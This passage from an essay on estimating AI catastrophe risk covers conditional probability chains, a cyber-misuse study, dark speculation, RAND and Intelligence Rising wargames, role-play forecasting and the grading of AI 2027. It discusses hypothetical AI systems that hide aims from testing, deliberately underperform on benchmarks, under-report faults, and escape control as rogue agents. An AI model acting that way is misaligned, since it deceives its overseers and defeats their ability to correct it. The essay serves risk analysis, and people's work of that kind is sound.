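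The result also depends on which expert gave which values. If one expert gave all five low values and another gave all five high ones, only the all-low and all-high combinations would reflect what either expert believes, and the average of those two is 1.8%. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, because mixing a pessimist's view of testing with an optimist's view of inheritance would produce totals that neither accepts.

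### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

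In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss. A model that could solve every task in the study's two benchmarks would increase it further. AI has improved a lot since then, so the results for that hypothetical model are probably more relevant by late 2026. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

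The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall may partly be a side effect of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

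In the ransomware scenario that both human experts and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. Differences in quantities can have this effect because the equation multiplies the quantities together. If the AI's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the experts' total would be about 37 times as large as the AI's, even if they agreed on every probability.

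There is no correct answer to compare the estimates with, and both the AI and the human experts made obvious mistakes. The AI sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, although by definition that model could also solve the easier ones. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. The human experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

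Some of the study's assumptions make the risk look higher than it is. It assumes that attackers can get around all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Its treatment of extreme losses probably makes the risk look lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare and prioritize risks. That seems right for comparisons within one scenario, such as which step of an attack AI helps most. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because they rest almost entirely on simulated experts.

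### When several steps share a cause

The 0.48% in the first table is correct only if each number is a conditional probability. Someone collecting estimates might instead ask three specialists separately how often developers miss hidden aims in testing, how often successors inherit aims, and how often managers ignore warning signs. Each specialist could give an accurate average, and the product would still be wrong, because a developer with weak oversight is likely to fail at all three steps.

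In the next table, there is a 40% chance that the developer has weak oversight. The averages are the same as before.

| Step | Weak oversight (40%) | Strong oversight (60%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing misses the aim | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Successors inherit it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The developer doesn't stop | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All three happen | 0.448 | 0.018 | 0.19 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10%, but the true chance of all three steps happening is 19%. The probabilities of the other three steps multiply to 4.8%, so the chance of all six steps happening is 0.91% instead of 0.48%.

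The difference arises because each failure is evidence that the developer's oversight is weak. Before testing, the chance of weak oversight is 40%. It rises to 64% if the tests miss the aim, and to 86% if the successors then inherit it. The correct conditional probabilities for the three steps are therefore 0.5, 0.52 and about 0.73. An expert who estimates the third step without considering the first two will probably say 0.5.

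Reminding experts only of the previous step may not be enough. The cyber study conditioned each step on the one before it, which gives the right answer only if a step can't happen without all the earlier ones. If experts in our example knew that the successors had inherited the aim but forgot that the tests had missed it, they would give 0.65 for the last step, and the total would be 0.81%, still too low.

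The best remedy is to include the shared cause in the model, as in the table. The developer can then also see what to fix. Halving the probability of any one step would halve the total, whereas moving from weak to strong oversight would cut it about 25-fold, from 2.15% to 0.09%. If nobody can identify the cause, analysts can use a copula, a mathematical function that can make the steps more likely to occur together in the model. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models to keep them simple. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect these dependencies.

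Shared causes can also lower the total. For example, an aim subtle enough to escape testing may also be too weak to do much damage. If experts gave a 20% chance of serious harm for unintended aims in general, but the chance is only 10% for aims that tests miss, using the 10% figure would halve the total.

If a model performs below its real ability on benchmarks, because testers didn't try hard enough or because it is hiding what it can do, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. According to Murray and colleagues, the chance of this could matter more than any other quantity in the risk models. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would all start from the same wrong scores.

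### Splitting steps and forgetting other routes

Splitting steps lowers the total, and a sceptic could exploit this. They could divide the last step of the automated-research scenario into five parts: network companies buy the successor, they rely on its fault reports, the successor under-reports faults, the faults build up, and a heatwave arrives. If each part has a 50% chance, which seems generous, all five together have only a 3% chance, and the total falls from 0.48% to 0.075%.

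The sceptic's arithmetic is correct, but the new figure is the probability of a narrower event. The original 0.2 was the chance of harm above the threshold by any route. The new figure covers only blackouts that happen in one particular way, so it excludes blackouts in a cold winter and failures in other industries.

Analysts can add the missing routes back with a simple formula. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is

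1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

With ten routes that each have the same 3% chance as the blackout, the chance of harm is about 27%. Multiplying by the 2.4% chance of reaching this point gives a total of 0.65%, nearly nine times the sceptic's figure. Applying the formula to ten complete scenarios as if they were unrelated would be wrong, because they share their first five steps. The total can't exceed 2.4%, however many routes there are at the end.

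Analysts sometimes also include a "leak" term, an extra probability for causes they haven't modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge they may have missed some routes. This may not matter much for an attack that criminals have carried out thousands of times. But for loss of control, a rough guess is easier to defend than zero, because the missing routes could easily outweigh those in the model.

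It also helps to ask the same expert for the overall chance of harm. If her answer is far higher than the combined probability of her scenarios, either she has other routes to harm in mind or one of the numbers is wrong.

### Dark speculation

Even careful estimators can only assess scenarios that somebody has written. Carpenter and colleagues call their proposal to pair scenario writers with insurers "dark speculation". The insurers' underwriters, who assess risks, work independently of the writers and estimate probability as well as cost. An agency, which could be public or private, runs each round:

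1. It writes one scenario with a clear chain of events.
2. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and starts on the next one.

Because the groups are separate, the underwriters can say that a terrifying scenario is extremely unlikely without criticising their own work. The writers could also withhold their own probabilities so that the underwriters don't stay close to them, as reviewers in the cyber study may have done after seeing finished numbers.

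Carpenter and colleagues built a mathematical model of the process. It divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Each round moves one from the first group to the second. An analyst who doesn't take part still knows about past events, but notices only a share *π* of the imagined ones. If the imagined catastrophes occur at a rate of *λ* per year and cost *ξ* on average, this analyst's estimate differs from the underwriters' by

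(*π* − 1) × *λ* × *ξ*

If the imagined catastrophes would happen once every 200 years and cost $100 billion each, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who notices 20% of them will underestimate that loss by $400 million a year, and will also underestimate how much losses could vary. Speculating gives the greatest advantage in the early rounds, before other analysts notice the same dangers on their own.

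However, the formula measures error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters' $500 million in this example is ten times too high, the true figure is $50 million, and the analyst who estimated $100 million is much closer than they are. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which is hard to verify for events that have never happened. They also find that when the underwriters overestimate a frightening scenario, a less imaginative analyst may avoid a needless ban. So the separation helps only if the underwriters are good at recognising unlikely stories.

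The model also makes these assumptions:

- **One catastrophe doesn't make another more likely.** In reality, attackers often copy a method that has worked, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport.
- **People remember and record everything they imagine.** Organisations lose reports and staff.
- **The scenarios don't overlap.** If two of them include the same blackout, adding up their losses counts it twice.
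- **Publishing a scenario doesn't change its probability.** Carpenter and colleagues point out that criminals could learn from it, or that a misaligned AI system might choose actions nobody has prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

The model is best understood as an explanation of how the process could help, because its main result follows largely from assuming that underwriters can estimate these risks without bias. Carpenter and colleagues say the best test is to try the process. In a small trial, underwriters could estimate probabilities for a mix of invented events and real near misses they hadn't heard of, to see whether they give the real ones higher probabilities.

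### The objection that the numbers are false precision

All the probabilities for the automated-research scenario are invented, yet "0.48%" looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or decide how to spend money. A single risk may also involve many interacting scenarios that don't fit into one score. They consider it an unsolved problem to present such estimates in a way that is both honest and useful.

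The danger is greatest when an estimate has to stay below a limit. American aviation guidance requires that failures preventing a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such claims with tests of individual parts and long records of how they fail. If an AI regulator set a limit of 0.5%, the automated-research scenario would pass at 0.48% or fail at 0.91%, depending only on whether someone had asked about oversight.

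One alternative is to use words or broad categories. The British government's National Risk Register places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact, and other analysts use bands that each cover a factor of ten or more. Bands are a sensible way to report a final result, but words are a poor way to calculate one. Analysts can't multiply "possible" by "unlikely", and two experts can agree that a risk is "low" when one means 5% and the other means 0.1%. An analyst using only words would have missed the error about oversight.

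Putting a number on each step helps people find out where they disagree. Suppose a second expert reviews the first table and arrives at 1.7% instead of 0.48% because she thinks testing would miss the aim 90% of the time instead of 50%, and that successors would inherit it 80% of the time instead of 40%. She accepts the other estimates. The two experts can then look for evidence on those two steps instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their uncertain cyber estimates.

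They also argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damages tenfold and annual losses don't change, the modelers have to explain why. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, each criminal group will carry out so many more attacks that security companies should notice. The test is imperfect because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. They also want to predict the results of experiments, where the cause would be clearer.

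This reply works much better for estimates of individual steps than for the total. The catastrophe in the automated-research scenario almost certainly won't happen whether its true chance is 0.48% or 5%, so we would learn almost nothing from its absence about which estimate was better. But an expert who says that testers miss half of all planted aims could be proved wrong within weeks.

A developer can use such estimates to compare safeguards and choose experiments, as long as it reports the range and says which steps have evidence behind them. It shouldn't use a figure like 0.48% to show that a system is safe enough to release. That decision should depend more on whether any reasonable set of estimates puts the risk above the limit, and in the small simulation above, some sets put the risk as high as 3.6%.

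## Using wargames to test how people would respond

In the automated-research scenario, managers see ambiguous warning signs and order an investigation while training continues. The author chose that response, and the 50% chance that the developer doesn't stop is a guess about how people behave under pressure. A wargame lets players make the decision. The player running the company may want to keep its lead over a rival, the player responsible for safety may want a pause, and both may be unaware of what the regulator has heard. They might choose something the author hadn't considered, such as pausing one project and moving its staff to another that relies on the same flawed model. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran such exercises while preparing AI 2027.

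### Designing a game

The designer starts with the question the game should answer. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises Elizabeth Bartels's classification of policy games, which gives them four possible purposes: drawing out how experts think a problem works, comparing decisions under different conditions, looking for new options, and judging players against a standard. A developer that wants to know whether giving one person the power to halt training would change players' decisions has to compare at least two versions of the game, one with that power and one without.

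Each player then needs a role with an aim, some power to act and, ideally, information that the others lack. The roles below are invented examples for the moment when the warning signs appear.

| Role | Aim | What only this player knows at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's chief executive | Release the next model before the rival does | A major investor will leave if the release slips |
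| Head of research | Keep the experiments running | Staff can't reproduce some of the results |
| Head of safety | Avoid releasing a dangerous model | Monitoring software has flagged odd changes to the scoring code |
| Regulator | Prevent harm without driving the developer abroad | An employee has complained anonymously |
| Rival's chief executive | Catch up | The rival's own model has behaved in a similar way |

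No single player has enough evidence to be sure that something is wrong, so the game tests whether players with reasons to keep quiet will combine their evidence.

The starting situation tells players the date, what has happened and what they have to decide. It should leave room for more than one sensible answer. A piece on cyber wargames in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, recommends including enough ambiguity for a good debate while making it very clear what the exercise is testing. If players are told that the model has a dangerous aim, almost all of them will stop training, and the designer will learn little.

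The organisers then release new information in stages. In this game they might first announce the rival's release date, then reveal that the scoring code has changed again. The order affects what the game tests. If players hear about the code after they have approved a release, the game tests whether they will reverse a public decision, which is harder than not making it. Organisers should write these updates beforehand so that they aren't tempted to steer the players towards the ending they expect.

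Someone also has to decide what each action leads to, such as whether engineers obey when the head of safety orders a pause without the chief executive's approval. Wargamers call this adjudication. A facilitator can decide, roll dice, or ask a "white cell", a neutral group whose only job is to judge the results of players' actions. Adjudicators bring their own views of how companies work, so one could decide that the order leads to a successful pause and another that it leads to a resignation.

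The organisers need a record of what players decided and why. One group might pause training because it fears an accident, and another because it fears a lawsuit. Their decisions look the same, but a promise of legal protection would change only the second group's. It helps to have players write down their own choices before the discussion starts, because a confident chief executive can otherwise make a divided group look unanimous.

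### Seminar, matrix and rule-based games

Games differ mainly in how freely players can act and how the organisers settle the results.

| | Seminar game | Matrix game | Rule-based game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What players do | Discuss a situation and recommend a response | Propose any action and argue that it would work, while others argue that it wouldn't | Choose actions that the rules allow and spend limited resources on them |
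| What settles the result | Often nothing, because the organisers have already written the next stage | An umpire weighs the arguments, often with a dice roll | Fixed rules, sometimes with dice |
| Best use | Finding missing plans and hidden disagreements | Finding moves the designers didn't foresee | Comparing many runs |
| Main weakness | Players don't face the results of their own choices | A persuasive player or biased umpire can shape the outcome | Nothing can happen that the rules leave out |

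Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" differently, for games in which organisers decide the results of actions using tables of each side's resources, which is closer to the last column. They also point out that a simple discussion of decisions takes an hour or two to run, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

Rule-based games suit researchers who want many comparable decisions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes one called Tantalus, built to study whether threats deter cyberattacks. Players choose an action before they receive threats from the others, so the researchers can record what each player intended before anyone tried to deter them. A seminar game on the same question would produce a richer discussion but very little quantitative data.

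For the automated-research scenario, a seminar game is a good way to find out who thinks they have the authority to halt training. A matrix game is better for seeing how the rival might exploit a pause.

### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND has run the largest known series of games about advanced AI. Its researchers use a seminar format called "The Day After", which they had applied to nuclear proliferation by the mid-1990s. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about attacks on computer systems that they ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went.

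The new games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they don't need to prepare. They usually play the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them, the players discuss what to recommend. A second briefing then changes the situation, usually for the worse.

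By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these games using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. The games totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, with about 13 players a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says the games are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's reports on individual scenarios share the main title *Infinite Potential*. One of them, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four games of Robot Insurgency, which they ran over two months beginning in spring 2025.

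The story begins in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world.

In all four games, players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI system acting on its own, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. Players had to choose between these responses because the United States can't easily prepare for war with China while working closely with it.

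Some suggested steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous machines. Every group also worried about another attack, and not knowing whether one was coming made players favour more aggressive action.

The players wanted to switch off the riskiest machines but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. Private companies own most of the systems the players were worried about, and foreign companies may have made many of the robots. Nobody had a good list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, or an estimate of how much harm disconnecting it would cause.

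In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown. All four groups wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They all thought international cooperation was essential and wanted a private line to the Chinese government to be set up before any such crisis. One group noticed that its plans depended on phone and internet links that the agents had probably compromised.

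Players left several questions open. In the two games that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players also disagreed about whether the government should build its own team to analyse AI systems quickly or rely on AI companies. Some proposed physical shutdown switches in robots and other products, but the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights.

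It took a few afternoons to learn that the possible responses conflict. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would need China's help in the second, and would have made that help much harder to get. This finding is more useful than the fact that players wanted to know who the attacker was, which isn't surprising because the designers had withheld it.

The evidence is weaker on what real officials would do. Of the 50 players across the four games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last game's players were all officials. The list of players' needs also came partly from RAND staff, who read the notes afterwards and included needs that players had only implied. And wanting something in a crisis doesn't prove it would help. Smith and colleagues suggest running the game again with players who can identify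 the attacker quickly, which would at least show whether that changes their advice.

Like the Treasury's exercise for insurers, Robot Insurgency starts with the attack already under way, so it provides no evidence about how likely rogue agents are to reach that point. For the automated-research scenario, a similar game could test how a government would handle the blackout. Testing whether the developer would stop requires a different game, with managers as the main players.

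### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support. Players generally agreed that the government needed a way to check such claims itself and a framework for working with AI companies. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American progress.

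The players didn't settle whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Those who feared falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so another intelligence report of the same kind probably wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

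In the wargame Viral Uplift, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and starts a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the game with 119 participants. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They remained divided over whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only amplifies them, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

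RAND's other scenarios include one called Cyber Surprise, and its European branch has used the same format for a cyber crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers can put pressure on its developer, but only by admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, they lose that leverage because another organisation releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

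The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not independently assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. These findings are among the most convincing in the series because the players were senior officials talking about their own governments.

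### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players advise a president, but they rarely see the results of their advice. In Intelligence Rising, a longer game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2017, players compete over several turns and have to deal with the consequences of their earlier actions.

Usually, four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some of their own choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, using dice and the teams' scores for budget, diplomatic influence ("soft power"), military strength ("hard power") and cyber power.

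Research follows a "technology tree", in which each advance makes others possible. "Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. A team that deploys it must roll dice to see whether it is safe. If several teams deploy systems, one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each have an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51%.

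Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They identified twelve groups of recurring patterns, including these:

- **Theft.** Teams in all the games commonly stole AI models or research secrets, and victims often found out too late to recover.
- **Races.** Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it themselves until near the end.
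- **Attacks by the losing side.** In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system.
- **Broken agreements.** Few games produced a deal to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, usually at least one team secretly broke it.
- **Late regulation.** Governments mostly dealt with problems that the last generation of AI had already caused. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

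No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, which is the most important result for the automated-research scenario. Facilitators gave teams the option to delay in almost every game, and many players knew a lot about AI safety. Some teams did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and those games often ended better.

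If these had been about 40 real developers chosen at random, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 7% of developers would delay. But the rules rewarded winning, and the game was about to end. A team that waits on the last turn gets nothing for it, while a real company that waits six months can still sell its product. I expect real managers to be more cautious, though the games do show that knowing about a danger isn't enough to make people stop.

 

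Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe other limitations. Three of them helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They worked partly from memory, because facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated people in Europe and North America with an interest in AI. The finding that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the risk therefore mainly reflects how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

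The designers also built some of the patterns into the rules. They wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The game therefore partly assumed slow regulation. The broken agreements are better evidence, since the rules allowed teams to keep their promises.

### What a game can prove

One game can be enough to expose a gap. If the players need someone to order a shutdown and nobody knows who has the authority, the organisers can ask a lawyer afterwards whether the law gives anyone that power. If it does, officials need to be told. The European officials' missing threshold is a gap of this kind, and governments can check it against their existing emergency plans. The check is necessary because players may not know about an existing plan, especially a secret one.

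A game can also show that a plan is unworkable. Suppose a developer's plan requires the head of safety to consult the board before halting training. In the game, the board takes three days to meet, and a rival releases its model on the second day. The developer has now found a problem that nobody noticed in the written plan. A plan's success in a game is weaker evidence than its failure, because the adjudicator may have been generous or the opponents unimaginative.

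Games are much worse at showing how likely an outcome is. If a developer runs four games, every group might carry on training. Even if half of all such groups would stop, that result would occur about 6% of the time. Running more games would give a better estimate of what players do under those rules, but it wouldn't show how closely the rules match the real company. Players may also act differently than they would in a real crisis, because they know that the game ends after two hours and that nobody will lose their job or die.

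Comparing two versions of a game avoids some of these problems, because any unrealistic features affect both. Imagine ten groups play a version in which the head of safety can halt training without anyone else's approval, and eight halt it. Ten other groups play without that rule, and three halt it. If the rule made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. So twenty games with five players each, or 100 players in total, would give only moderate evidence that the rule works.

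### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

RAND doesn't use its games to predict what will happen, but some evidence suggests that role-play can do this. In 1999 managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how its competitors would behave in a new market. The managers ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected. One manager later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that "the role-playing exercise had already foretold the future". Green wanted to know whether this was more than luck.

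Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, disguised descriptions of six real conflicts. Some students read a description and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same. Other students acted out the conflict, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. The role-players matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for the students who used only their judgement.

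Critics suggested that game theory might work better on other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore used three new conflicts, of types that game theorists had chosen to study, along with five of the original six.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
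| Dutch artists protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree over a large investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
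| Iraq and Syria come close to war over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play gave the most accurate forecasts in all eight conflicts. If role-play and game theory were equally likely to win each time, the chance of role-play winning all eight would be 1 in 256. Combining the role-play forecasts for each conflict gave the right answer in seven of the eight. Before seeing any results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically expected game theorists to do better, predicting that they would be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%.

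However, eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. He also left out the sixth original conflict, which didn't involve interaction between the parties. Judging by his averages, game theorists did about as well as role-players on it. J. Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, had already used three of the eight in his own work, so they may have suited role-play. Without those three, role-play is still well ahead, with 66% against 38% for game theorists and 43% for students' judgement.

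Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the first study's design, if anything, favoured game theory. He has published with Green, so he isn't an independent judge. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied to the other commentators that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion. New experiments by independent researchers, using different conflicts, would be more persuasive than either paper.

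Role-play may work because a role changes how people see the facts. Green describes an experiment in which people read the same material about a legal dispute. Those told to act for one side gave different estimates of a fair judgement from those told to act for the other. Someone judging from outside has to imagine both points of view at once and guess how each side will react to the other.

These results support using role-play for steps like "the developer doesn't stop", where a few people with different interests have to make a decision. But we can't assume that an AI wargame would be right 62% of the time, because Green's players chose from a few options in real conflicts that were accurately described to them. In an AI scenario, the description is itself a guess. A game might correctly predict how managers would respond to altered scoring code and still be useless if the real warning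 signs look completely different.

### Language models as players

A language model can play thousands of wargames in a day, whereas twenty games with people take months to organise. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play out 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them.

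Neither study shows what people would do. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. When a model wrote out a discussion between the players, they were unrealistically polite to one another. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions. A game about whether the head of safety will stand up to the chief executive depends on the kind of disagreement that was missing from these simulated discussions.

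All of these models are now out of date, and newer ones may imitate people better. Researchers could test this by repeating Green's experiment with models as the role-players. They would need recent or unpublished conflicts, because a model might recognise an old one from its training data despite the disguise.

Until someone does that, models are most useful for testing the game. A designer can run it a thousand times to find rules that make one side win every time, or to see whether a small change in the briefing reverses the result, and then use human players only for the final version. Models are also the natural choice for any role that an AI system would have in reality, such as advising the developer's managers on whether to stop, but a model that detects that the exercise is a test may give more careful advice than it would in a real crisis.

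## Grading a scenario's predictions against events

A wargame can suggest how managers might respond to warning signs, but nobody can know whether the signs will appear on schedule until the dates arrive. Some of the dates in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) have now arrived. Its authors and several outsiders have graded the scenario, and their results differ partly because they counted different things.

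### Turning a story into predictions

A prediction in a story needs a quantity, a date, a source for the answer and criteria for resolving doubtful cases before anyone can grade it. AI 2027 says that by late 2025 AI models are "frequently updated to newer versions". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counted this as correct, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably versions of the same base model. A reader who commented on the post gave the prediction only a B or B− because they took "frequently" to mean every day or week, which the wording also allows.

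A version that people could grade might be:

> Between 1 July and 31 December 2025, OpenAI will release at least three new versions of its main model, according to its public release notes. A version counts if it has a new name or number and ordinary paying customers can use it. Smaller, cheaper variants don't count. If OpenAI stops publishing release notes, the prediction is void.

This version is clearer but loses part of the meaning. The original was about retraining the same model, but outsiders can only guess which models share a base, so the new version counts releases, which people can observe. Outsiders also can't check the first step of the automated-research scenario, because the answer is in the developer's private records. The scenario's author would have to name someone with access to those records or choose a public measurement.

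Some cases remain doubtful even when a prediction is carefully worded. AI 2027 predicted that ordinary use would produce no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. A footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted. Then Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. The authors couldn't say whether this counted. Naming an outside judge beforehand would have helped.

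Companies' predictions are also often too vague to grade as written. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define Anthropic's "powerful AI" precisely enough to prove the prediction right or wrong. It also asks for intermediate predictions, so that people could check the company's forecast before the final date.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. For each prediction, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

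Here are two invented forecasters.

| Prediction | Happened? | Forecaster A | Score | Forecaster B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents do more than half of the research by the deadline | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Testers miss more than half of planted aims | No | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| A developer pauses training after a safety finding | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
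| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.19 |

A was more confident than B about both events that happened, but lost more on the one that didn't.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state one's real belief.

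Most sentences in a scenario have no probability attached, and authors include many details they consider unlikely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the scenario's AI systems acquire. A grader could treat each sentence as a 100% forecast, which would make the Brier score the share that turned out wrong, but this would overstate authors' confidence in such details.

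### How AI 2027 was made

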